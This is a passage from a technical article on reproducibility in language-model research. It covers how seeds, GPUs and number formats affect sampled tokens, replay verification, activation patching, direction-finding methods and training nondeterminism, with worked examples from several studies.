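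The user with the exponential numbers already knew that drawing the random numbers on the CPU and copying them to the GPU keeps the GPU's size from affecting them. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this means copying about 600 kilobytes for every token generated. The researcher has to do this from the start, because PyTorch's CPU and GPU generators produce different streams from the same seed, so a colleague cannot use the CPU to recover noise that the researcher drew on a GPU. Both should also use the same PyTorch release.

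Inverse transform sampling is another option. The program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one uniform random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. This requires only one random number per generated token, which is far below any GPU's thread limit and takes almost no time to draw on the CPU.

### The same random numbers, different scores

Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, choose tokens by the Gumbel-max method, according to Karvonen and colleagues. For each token $i$, the program draws a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. It multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's score $z_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

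$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i).$$

This picks each token with exactly the probability $p_i$ that the temperature formula gives. To see why, let $E_i = e^{-(z_i/T + g_i)}$, so the token with the highest total has the smallest $E_i$. Each $E_i$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a rate of $e^{z_i/T}$. The probability that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is $p_i$. This is also why vLLM can draw exponential numbers instead of Gumbel ones.

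All the randomness is in $g_i$. Once the seed has fixed the noise, choosing a token is an ordinary calculation, and a different GPU can change the result only by changing the scores. Let $L$ be the winning token's lead over the runner-up after the noise is added, and suppose that no score differs between the two GPUs by more than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by $\varepsilon$ and a rival's rises by $\varepsilon$, which leaves a lead of $L - 2\varepsilon$. The token therefore cannot change if

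$$L > 2\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives "seven" a score of 3.0 and "eight" a score of 1.5, which makes "seven" about 4.5 times as likely. If the noise is 0.20 for "seven" and 1.66 for "eight", the totals are 3.20 and 3.16, and "seven" wins by 0.04. Du and colleagues found a typical shift of about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16. If no score moved by more than that, switching formats could change the winner only when the lead was at most 0.052, as it is here.

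At temperature zero, a token is at risk only when the model's top two scores are nearly tied. With sampling, the noise can create a near-tie between any two plausible tokens. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the gap between their scores shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the share of draws in which the token changes is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,|\delta|}{T}.$$

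With $\delta = 0.026$ and $T = 1$, an even choice between two tokens changes in about 0.65% of draws, and a choice in which one token has 99% of the probability changes in about 0.026%. Most mismatches should therefore occur where the model is uncertain.

Many samplers first discard all but the $k$ highest-scoring tokens (top-k) or all but the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability (top-p). A tiny change in a score can push a token past the cutoff, however large its lead would have been, so the bound holds only if both GPUs keep the same tokens. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the checking run had filtered out only about 4 or 5 of every 10,000 sampled tokens.

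### How often tokens match under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often two platforms pick the same token when they share the seed and all the preceding text. They had three models answer 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-k and top-p filters. They ran the models with vLLM on H200 and A100 GPUs, either singly or in groups of four that shared the model, and with Hugging Face's software on an H200.

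They then fed every finished text back through the model on a single H200. At each position, they recomputed the scores, added the noise from the original seed and checked whether the token with the highest resulting score was the one in the text. The table shows the share of tokens that matched.

| Model | One H200 | Four H200s | One A100 | Four A100s | H200 with Hugging Face | One H200, wrong seed |
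|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 85% |

The two smaller models had match rates of over 98%, the figure Karvonen and colleagues use to summarize the result, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate fell to 97% on a single A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on what else is in the batch, which may partly explain the greater variation.

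As the last column shows, 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because the model often assigned nearly all the probability to one token, which would have been picked whatever the noise. The shared seed matters only for the remaining tokens. It reduced mismatches from 24% to about 1% for Llama, but only from 15% to 3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on one A100.

The table also shows that the A100 and H200 must have produced largely the same noise from the same seed in these tests. Otherwise, the two 8-billion-parameter models would have matched at rates closer to those in the last column. Other pairs of GPUs may not produce matching noise, and a researcher can check a pair in advance by drawing a few hundred thousand numbers on each from the same seed and comparing them.

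### From one token to a whole rollout

A match rate of 98% per token sounds high, but a rollout matches only if every token does. If each token matches with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a rollout of $n$ tokens matches with probability $0.98^n$:

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13, \qquad 0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004.$$

Half the rollouts would have diverged by the 35th token. If each of the researcher's 10,000 rollouts were 500 tokens long, the expected number that matched from start to finish would be 0.4. These figures are very sensitive to the match rate per token. At 99.4%, which is about what the spread of Karvonen and colleagues' Llama results implies, about 55% of 100-token rollouts and 5% of 500-token rollouts would match completely.

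Token mismatches are only roughly independent because they cluster where the model is uncertain. A rollout consisting of a routine calculation may contain few uncertain tokens, while one that tries several approaches may contain many. Suppose half the rollouts match at 99.9% per token and the other half at 96.1%. The average is still 98%, but about 30% of 500-token rollouts would match in full, almost all of them from the first group. Using a single average rate can therefore underestimate the share of fully matching rollouts by a factor of thousands.

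After the first mismatch, the seed no longer makes the two texts match. The colleague's program still adds the same noise at each position, but to scores the model computed from a different preceding text. The rest of the rollout is in effect a new sample, so the colleague's accuracy can differ from the researcher's by chance despite the shared seed.

### Shared seeds and a lost one in a theorem-proving study

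In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested whether language models prove theorems more often when they see their own failed proofs and the resulting error messages. A program called Lean checked every proof. In one set of experiments, Qwen3.6-27B made up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems, with ten separate runs per problem in most conditions. Li and Li used the same checkpoint, software versions and set of seeds throughout, and they name the versions.

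However, they split the model across four GPUs for some conditions in August and across two for the others in September. Changing the number of GPUs can change the sampled text, so the texts could differ even where two conditions used the same prompt and seed. A small difference can also grow where the prompt includes earlier failures, because one changed token in the first attempt can alter the prompts for the 63 attempts that follow.

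The conclusions don't depend on matching texts, because Li and Li compare success rates across many runs. In one comparison, the model's success rate was 0.8 percentage points higher when it saw only its earlier error messages (tested on four GPUs) than when it made fresh attempts (tested on two), with a 95% interval from −13.2 to +16.4 points. A shift of a point or two from the change in GPU count would have made little difference given such a wide interval.

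The study's 11 problems came from a list that Li and Li describe as a random draw of 12 from a pool of 171. Nobody can confirm that the draw was random, because Li and Li kept neither the seed nor the script for it. They did publish the list, so anyone can run the experiment on the same problems. All four problems set aside for developing the prompts were among the 11. Li and Li put the chance of this at about 1 in 69,000 if someone had chosen the four independently of the list, and they conclude that the four came from it.

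Li and Li's description of their bootstrap shows what a methods section needs to state besides the seed. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the other model they tested, they give the seed (20260913), the generator (NumPy's default, PCG64) and the order of the problems before resampling (alphabetical by identifier). The generator matters because the same seed produces a different sequence in Python's built-in generator, which they use for another analysis. The order matters because the generator picks positions in a list, so the same random numbers would select different problems if a reader sorted the list differently.

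### Replaying saved tokens

A colleague can avoid divergence by starting from the researcher's saved rollouts. They feed each prompt and its saved answer through the model as one text, and the model computes scores and activations at every position. Because the program never samples a token, a rounding difference at one position cannot change the words that follow. The only remaining differences are small numerical ones between platforms.

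Replay is also faster than regeneration, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text's tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times in practice. The colleague needs the exact formatting around the prompt and the saved token numbers, since converting the text back into tokens may split it differently.

Differences in prompt formatting can affect a model's answers more than differences in rounding. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies that host Llama-3.1-8B, then replayed the answers on their own copy of the model. Answers from three of the companies diverged more than those from the other two. Two of the three used an older chat template (the standard text that marks where each message begins and ends) with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the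 difference. A researcher who replays such answers with the current template would compute activations for a text that the hosted model never processed.

If the researcher has also published the seed, replay can test whether her rollouts came from the model and settings she named. For each saved token $s$, the colleague finds the token $r$ that wins in the replay and calculates how far ahead it is:

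$$m = (z_r + T g_r) - (z_s + T g_s).$$

If the tokens match, $m$ is zero. If they differ only because of rounding, and both machines kept the same tokens after filtering, $m$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, by the same argument as before. A large $m$ at many positions therefore suggests that the machines used different models, seeds or settings.

When Karvonen and colleagues sampled Llama's answers on an A100 with the right seed, $m$ was at most 0.12 for about 99.9% of the tokens that survived filtering. With the wrong seed, it was above 2 for more than 10% of them. They could also detect almost perfectly from batches of 300 tokens when someone had compressed the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4 bits.

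Smaller changes were harder to detect. With the same model, the average of $m$ reliably distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the hardware matched, but not when the researchers accepted A100 and H200 results as equally valid. The colleague therefore gets a stricter test by replaying on the original type of GPU than by replaying on whatever hardware is available.

Without the seed, replay gives much less evidence of where a text came from, because a model will compute activations for any text, including one a person wrote by hand. Karvonen and colleagues note that methods that compare only activations can confirm that a model would produce those activations for a given text, but not that it sampled the text. For the researcher's probe, replay can show that the activations match the saved rollouts, but linking the rollouts to her sampling procedure requires the seed.

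### Testing distributions when no seed is available

Some providers of hosted models do not let users set a seed, or do not disclose how they use it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model she sampled in June is the one she sampled in March cannot expect the texts to match. She can instead use a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets of texts could have come from the same probability distribution.

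Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the test needs only samples of text from the two sources, with no access to scores or seeds. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a function $k$ that measures how similar two texts are. In this case, the similarity comes from comparing the texts position by position and counting where their characters or tokens differ. If $x$ and $x'$ are texts from the first source and $y$ and $y'$ are texts from the second, the squared discrepancy is

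$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar texts are within each source, and the last measures how similar they are between sources. If both sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible answers. The March model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the June model 50% of the time, and $k$ is 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Two March answers agree with probability 0.58, two June answers with probability 0.50, and a March answer and a June answer with probability 0.50. The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2(0.50) = 0.08. In practice, the researcher would estimate this discrepancy from her samples, then shuffle the labels "March" and "June" many times to see how often chance gives a value at least as large.

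Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, which Karvonen and colleagues also describe, is suited to checking an open-weight model that someone else hosts. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from a copy run locally. The local copy scores all the answers, and the tester records where the host's answer ranks among them. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks across prompts indicates that the model or its settings differ.

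These tests need more data than a comparison with a shared seed because one distribution can produce many different texts. Zhu and colleagues' test could not reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original, whereas Karvonen and colleagues report detecting such differences within a few thousand tokens when they knew the seed. A test that finds no difference may have too few samples, so the researcher should work out beforehand how large a change her sample could detect. She also needs to have kept the March rollouts, since a hosted model may no longer be available for a later comparison.

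## Measuring activations and circuits again on another GPU

When a colleague replays the researcher's saved rollouts on another GPU, the text stays the same and the activations differ only slightly. Averaging the activations usually shrinks the difference, but sorting them into categories or searching for the best direction among them can give a different result from the researcher's.

### Averages, correlations and probes

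Suppose each entry of an activation differs between the two GPUs by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent across rollouts, averaging an entry over $n$ rollouts reduces the standard deviation of its error to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sigma/100$ for 10,000 rollouts. Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction, as they might if the colleague's software used a different number format.

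Small errors also have little effect on correlations. If a quantity varies across rollouts with standard deviation $s$, independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiply its correlation with any other variable by $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/s^2}$. When $\sigma$ is 1% of $s$, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.59997. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it stays the same unless the errors change that order.

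The researcher's linear probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ and predicts "correct" if the score is positive. An error $\delta$ in the activation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is typically about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$ because the errors in the 4,096 entries partly cancel. The prediction flips only if the original score was closer to zero than the size of this change.

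Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the new GPU shifts them by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 0.16% of the predictions would flip, or 3 of the 2,000 test rollouts. Even if all three went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.15 percentage points, far less than the eight-point width of the researcher's interval.

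The colleague may also refit the probe on the new activations. If the probe is fitted by logistic regression with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights, there is a single best solution. A small change in the data moves that solution by at most $g/\lambda$, where $g$ is the size of the resulting change in the gradient at the old solution. With a weak penalty, the weights can therefore move a long way, especially along directions in which the activations hardly vary. This barely affects accuracy, but it matters to anyone interpreting the direction $w$.

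### Activation patches

A probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers often change the activation and watch the output. In an activation patch, they might run a model on "The king from Paris said that" but replace the activation at "king" with the one from the same sentence about a queen. They then compare the scores of two possible next tokens:

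$$D = z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}}.$$

The patch succeeds if $D$ becomes positive. A small error in the patched activation changes $D$ by roughly the dot product of the error and the gradient of $D$, and the remaining layers add more rounding errors. For most prompts, these errors change $D$ slightly but not its sign. But a patch that leaves $D$ close to zero can succeed on one GPU and fail on another.

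Researchers often divide the effect of a patch by the difference between the two unpatched prompts:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{king}}}{D_{\text{queen}} - D_{\text{king}}}.$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, warns that the denominator can be close to zero. An error of 0.05 in $D_{\text{patched}}$ changes the recovery by about 0.01 if the denominator is 4, but by 0.5 if it is 0.1. A few pairs with denominators that small can dominate an average over hundreds. Dropping prompts that the model barely distinguishes prevents this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) keep only prompt pairs that the model answers correctly with a score gap above 1, so the denominator for their pairs would always exceed 2.

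### Methods that search for a direction

Many analyses begin by finding the directions along which a set of activations varies most, usually with a singular value decomposition. When two directions have nearly equal variance, a tiny error can rotate them. If the variances are $1+g$ and 1, and an error adds a covariance of $e$ between them, the directions rotate by an angle $\theta$ given by

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{g}.$$

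For $e = 0.001$, the rotation is about 0.6 degrees if the gap $g$ is 0.1 and about 32 degrees if the gap is 0.001. The plane containing both directions does not change, so a colleague who keeps both gets almost the same result as before. A colleague who keeps only the first direction may get a noticeably different result.

Other methods involve training a small model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), in its simplest form, looks for one direction in activation space that represents a concept such as gender. It starts from a guess and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until swapping two prompts' values along that direction changes the model's answer as intended. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that may hold many thousands.

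Unlike penalized logistic regression, these problems are non-convex, which means that the loss can have many valleys. Consider two runs that differ by a small distance $\Delta$. In one dimension, a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \approx (1 - \eta c)\,\Delta,$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the loss. Inside a valley $c$ is positive, so the runs draw together. On a ridge between two valleys $c$ is negative and they move apart. If $\eta c = -0.1$, 150 steps (the number Liu and Chen use for DAS, though with a more elaborate optimizer) multiply the distance by about 1.6 million. That would turn a difference in the seventh decimal place into one in the first. Real runs would leave the ridge sooner, but they might end up in different valleys.

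The colleague avoids this problem by reusing the researcher's direction or dictionary instead of training a new one. Applying it is a fixed calculation, much like applying the probe. Some sparse autoencoders keep only the largest feature values or set values below a cutoff to zero, so a few features near the cutoff may still switch on or off.

### One GPT-2 configuration on two GPUs

Liu and Chen reran an experiment that combines most of these steps. They wanted to detect patches that produce the expected answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary text. Nobody knows for certain which patches do this in a normal model, so they added 24 artificial units to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The units stay at zero on every benchmark prompt but can become active when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching the units off shows which patches depended on them.

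For each configuration, Liu and Chen tried 1,500 interventions, including ordinary patches and several versions of DAS. They then used the AUROC to measure how well six detectors could identify the interventions that relied on the hidden units. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

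They ran one configuration of the pronoun task on a consumer GPU and again on an NVIDIA H20, with the same seed, code and hyperparameters. The table shows the AUROCs for two questions. The first covers all interventions, and the positives are those in which the hidden units supplied more than half of the final score gap. The second covers only successful interventions, and the positives are those whose answer flips when the hidden units are turned off.

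| Detector | All, original GPU | All, H20 | Successful, original GPU | Successful, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-PCA distance at the patched layer | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the patched layer | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm 1 of Grant and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| HPC with range limits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
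| HPC with local projection | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is Liu and Chen's own method. It reruns the patched model while keeping each later unit within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the score gap disappears. Over all interventions, its AUROCs were the same on both GPUs to two decimal places. Among successful interventions, HPC's AUROCs fell by 0.10 and 0.11, and Algorithm 1's fell by 0.21, from a useful level to chance.

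The cases behind these AUROCs changed as well. On the original GPU, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions depended on the hidden units, compared with 66 of 853 on the H20. The number that did not depend on them barely changed, from 778 to 787, so the drop in successes was among those that the detectors were supposed to find.

Fewer positives make an AUROC less certain, but that does not seem to explain the largest shift, which was 0.21 for Algorithm 1. If the interventions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.02 in the original run and 0.04 in the rerun, so the shift would be about five times the combined standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because the interventions share prompts and directions, but probably not by enough to explain the whole shift.

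Liu and Chen attribute the differences to the singular value decompositions and to DAS. The decompositions may have had a larger effect than Liu and Chen suggest, because half of the hidden units respond to directions among the 64 with the most variance and half to directions among the 200 with the least. If the program builds these directions from random coefficients in the computed basis, the same seed gives different hidden units whenever the basis rotates. The H20 run would then have tested the detectors on a slightly different model.

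The success rates are consistent with this. DAS trained with the hidden units present succeeded 98.6% of the time on the first GPU and 99.5% on the second. A restricted version that avoids the main directions succeeded 12.1% of the time on the first GPU and 8.9% on the second. Since each type of intervention makes up about a seventh of the total, these two together account for only about 5 of the 171 lost successes. The rest came from ordinary patches and from DAS trained on the unmodified model.

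Liu and Chen did not isolate the cause of the shift, and they report only one rerun of one configuration. Without a repeat on the original GPU, nobody can tell how much of the shift would have occurred on the same machine.

HPC's stability over all interventions is also less impressive because this configuration makes it easy to achieve. The hidden units are always zero on ordinary prompts, so HPC with range limits switches them off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the positives. When a detector separates positives from negatives almost perfectly, small errors rarely reverse the order of a pair.

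The two runs lacked estimate agreement for any tolerance below 0.2. They had conclusion agreement on which detector was best, because the detectors ranked in the same order on both GPUs, with HPC first and local-PCA distance last. But the runs led to opposite conclusions about whether Algorithm 1 beats chance. For this reason, Liu and Chen sensibly report results only as averages over many configurations.

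### A stable score and unstable codes

*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026), a robotics study, found that the GPU had almost no effect on one measurement and a clear effect on another. The program it studied describes the motion between two video frames with eight codes from a vocabulary of 128. To choose each code, the program computes a vector and picks the nearest of 128 reference vectors.

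Jadhav trained versions of this program so that their codes would group drawn shapes as a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movement, does. To score a version, Jadhav measured the distance between its codes for each pair of five shapes, then computed the rank correlation between these ten distances and the corresponding ten from the brain recordings. Every checkpoint that Jadhav scored on more than one of four GPU types (two kinds of A100, an A30 and an A10) got the same score to every digit. On a CPU, two of the versions got a different value for one recording session.

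When Jadhav encoded frames of robot video on an A30 and an A100, between 2.5% and 8% of 10,240 code assignments differed between the two GPUs. Jadhav therefore uses a single type of GPU for comparisons that involve robot video.

One measurement used drawings and the other used robot video, so part of the contrast may come from the data. Even with the same inputs, changed codes would have little effect on the score, because it averages at least 128 codes for each shape. Ranking the distances then removes the effect of any change that leaves their order intact. With ten distances and no ties, the rank correlation for a session can only change in steps of about 0.012, so an identical score does not mean that the codes or the distances were identical.

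A nearest-category assignment has no such protection. Let $c_1$ be the nearest reference vector to $h$ and $c_2$ the runner-up. The distance from $h$ to the boundary between them is

$$\frac{\lVert h-c_2\rVert^2 - \lVert h-c_1\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert},$$

and an error that moves $h$ further than this towards $c_2$ changes the code. How many codes change therefore depends on how many vectors lie near a boundary as well as on the size of the errors. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changed 74% of the codes in a trained version of the program but only 2% in an untrained one. Jadhav concludes that training had placed many inputs close to a boundary.

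These measurements allow a rough comparison of causes:

| What changed | Codes that differed |
|---|---|
| GPU, from A30 to A100 | 2.5% to 8% of 10,240 |
| Number format, from FP32 to TF32 | 21% of 2,048 |
| Number format, from FP32 to BF16 | 74% of 2,048 |
| Training seed | 96% of 10,240 |

TF32 is an NVIDIA format that speeds up FP32 matrix multiplication by rounding the inputs to 10 mantissa bits, and a program can use it without the user noticing. The figure for the training seed takes into account that the two versions may use different codes for the same motion. Even after the best possible relabelling, they agreed on 4.1% of the codes, compared with 3.9% if Jadhav paired them at random. The versions differed in training length (150,000 and 99,000 steps) as well as seed. Both reconstructed video frames well, which suggests that the training objective only weakly constrains the choice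 of codes.

### A control that depended on one draw

Seeds also affect analyses of a single finished model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for circuits that produce induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A circuit is a small group of attention heads that together produce a behaviour. Each layer splits its attention operation among several heads.

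To test a circuit, Xu sets the output of its heads to zero and measures how far accuracy falls. Removing any group of heads might lower accuracy, so Xu also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If the circuit matters and the other heads in those layers do not, removing the circuit should lower accuracy, while removing the random heads should leave it near its starting value.

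Pythia 1B, an open-weight model, had an accuracy of 4.05% before Xu removed any attention heads. Removing the 11 heads that passed a fairly loose screen for induction lowered accuracy to zero. Removing random heads instead, with Xu's usual seed, raised it from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more seeds gave an average of 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range of 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tested several explanations for the increase and found no consistent mechanism.

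Results for two other models varied less. For OLMo 1B, the first seed gave 0.90% and eight more averaged 1.12%. For OLMoE 1B-7B, the first seed gave 6.55% and eight more averaged 6.73%, although individual seeds ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. Relying on one seed is risky even then, because a single draw cannot show how much results vary between draws. If the first seed for Pythia 1B had given 4%, nobody would have investigated further, while a result of 0.65% would have made random heads seem almost as important as the circuit.

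This variation comes from the seed, which determines which heads the program removes, and not from rounding. A colleague can therefore repeat the control on any GPU if Xu publishes the list of heads. Small circuits may not need a seed at all, because a researcher could test every possible control group. For example, a stricter screen for Pythia 1B selects three heads, one in layer 4 and two in layer 7. With eight heads per layer, there are only $7 \times 15 = 105$ possible control groups.

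### Agreement between seeds

When a sparse autoencoder is retrained on the same model and data with a different seed, often fewer than half of its features recur, according to Barez and colleagues, who cite work by Paulo and Belrose. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary much more. A claim that rests on one rare feature is therefore weak unless the feature also appears under other seeds.

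Barez and colleagues propose a general measure of this stability. A researcher applies a method with $K$ seeds and obtains sets of features or circuit components $\mathcal{F}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{F}_K$. The agreement is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_j).$$

There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the similarity function sim depends on the method. For sparse autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose compare the directions of the features and match them one-to-one so that the matched features are as similar as possible. For circuits, one could divide the number of heads that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of four heads with three in common would score 3/5, or 0.6.

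Average agreement can hide how the runs differ. Three runs with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have an agreement of 0.5, as do three runs whose similarities are all 0.5. In the first case, two runs gave nearly the same result and the third gave a different one. Agreement also depends on what counts as a match, and it should be compared with the level expected by chance, because large sets drawn from a small pool overlap by accident.

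A method can make the same mistake every time, so high agreement does not show that a finding is correct. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with hidden units of the three easily detectable types present. Between 81% and 100% of its successes depended on those units, varying by model and type, so DAS kept finding the artificial route instead of the model's own. Barez and colleagues therefore treat causal validity as a separate requirement. They require researchers to show that removing the components disrupts the behaviour, that the components are enough to produce it, and that they have little effect on other behaviours.

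Low agreement does not prove there was an error either. Several dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well, so different seeds can return different but equally usable ones. When the seeds were used to train the language model itself, the resulting models may work differently. Xu trained a model with 51 million weights six times and found a different set of important heads each time. In one of these models, removing the four heads identified as important in that model reduced accuracy on a retrieval task from 84% to 15%, while removing the four identified in a second model left it at 84%.

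Comparing lists of heads can also mislead, as the same pair of models shows. The two lists had no heads in common, so their agreement would be zero. Yet removing the first model's heads from the second model lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the second model's own heads (27%). Xu takes this to mean that both models use the first set. However, the random control for the second model covered only layers 6 and 7. The first set is in layer 0, where removing any four heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

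The formula for agreement between seeds can also measure the effect of changing the GPU if the colleague keeps the seed fixed and takes each $\mathcal{F}_i$ from a different platform. If agreement between GPUs is much higher than agreement between seeds, most of the variation comes from the choice of seed. If the two are about equal, changing the GPU has about the same effect as drawing a new seed, and the colleague should expect a retrained autoencoder to differ from the original as much as two of the researcher's own autoencoders with different seeds differ from each other.

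## Rerunning a training run and the analysis of its checkpoints

Suppose the researcher next asks when, during training, a model's activations begin to predict whether its answer will be correct. She needs a series of checkpoints from a training run, and training is harder to repeat than sampling. While a model writes text its weights stay fixed, so a colleague can stop two runs from drifting apart by replaying the saved tokens. In training, every step changes the weights:

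$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, b_t).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on the batch $b_t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A rounding error in the gradient goes into the new weights, and the program computes the next gradient from those. If two machines round step $t$ differently by $r_t$, the distance between their weights in one dimension becomes

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta c)\,\Delta_t + r_t,$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the loss. The first term is the one that governs two runs of DAS, and the second adds a new error at every step. A run of 100,000 steps adds 100,000 of these errors, and each one affects all the steps after it.

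### Where the differences enter

A researcher can start every rerun from the same random initial weights by saving them to a file before training. Data order takes more care because several worker processes often load the data, each with its own random generators. PyTorch's documentation recommends a short function that seeds Python's and NumPy's generators in every worker. Dropout draws new random numbers at each step, usually on the GPU, so it can switch off different parts of the network on GPUs of different sizes, even with the same seed.

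The backward pass, which computes the gradient by working back from the loss through the layers, can vary even on one machine with every seed fixed. Atomic additions are rare in the forward pass, but some attention implementations use them here. PyTorch's 2026 documentation describes the backward pass of its four implementations as follows:

| Attention implementation | Default behaviour | With deterministic algorithms required |
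|---|---|---|
| Math | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Flash | Varies, because threads add atomically | Uses a deterministic version |
| Efficient | Can vary, because it may split the work across keys | Does not split the work |
| cuDNN | Varies | PyTorch turns this implementation off |

The guarantee for the Math version also depends on the user having required deterministic algorithms. That setting has an easily misused option to warn instead of stopping with an error. With the option on, the Flash, Efficient and cuDNN versions print one warning and then run their nondeterministic code.

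When several GPUs share a batch, each computes the gradient for its part, and an all-reduce adds the results. Changing the number of GPUs regroups the sum, as does using one GPU to process the batch in pieces. Jadhav used one GPU in the robotics study of the program Moto, adding up the gradients of eight pieces of 32 samples. Moto's developers had trained its motion vocabulary on four GPUs with 256 samples per step.

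Software can change the result of a rerun much more than rounding does. Jadhav found that Moto's code for a later training stage cleared the accumulated gradient just before the last part of each batch, so each step drew 512 samples but learned from only 128. Jadhav confirmed this behaviour on a toy model but did not confirm it with Moto's developers. Anyone who rebuilt that stage from its nominal batch size would train a different model.

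Long runs on rented machines also stop and restart. To continue as it would have without the interruption, the program has to restore the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random generators and the position in the data. If it resumes on another type of chip, the rounding changes.

### Varying one source at a time

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured the effect of each source of nondeterminism. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-14, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. For each source, they trained 100 models, varying that source and holding the others fixed. One source, NVIDIA's cuDNN library, has no seed, so they could only switch its nondeterminism on or off. Switching it off slowed training by about 15%.

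They also trained 100 models identically, except that before each run they changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount that FP32 can represent. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy in percentage points and the share of test images on which two models from the same group disagreed.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
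| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the first four sources of variation contributed independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26. Any one of these sources, or changing a single bit, is enough to produce most of the variation. Fixing the seeds for the weights, data and cropping therefore barely reduces the variation if cuDNN is left nondeterministic.

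This also makes it misleading to assign each source a share of the variation. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, fixed the initial weights and the batches to isolate the effect of the GPU. According to *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022), they attributed around 74% of the variation in test accuracy to the GPU. Deterministic kernels would not necessarily remove 74% of it, because different seeds could produce nearly as much variation on their own.

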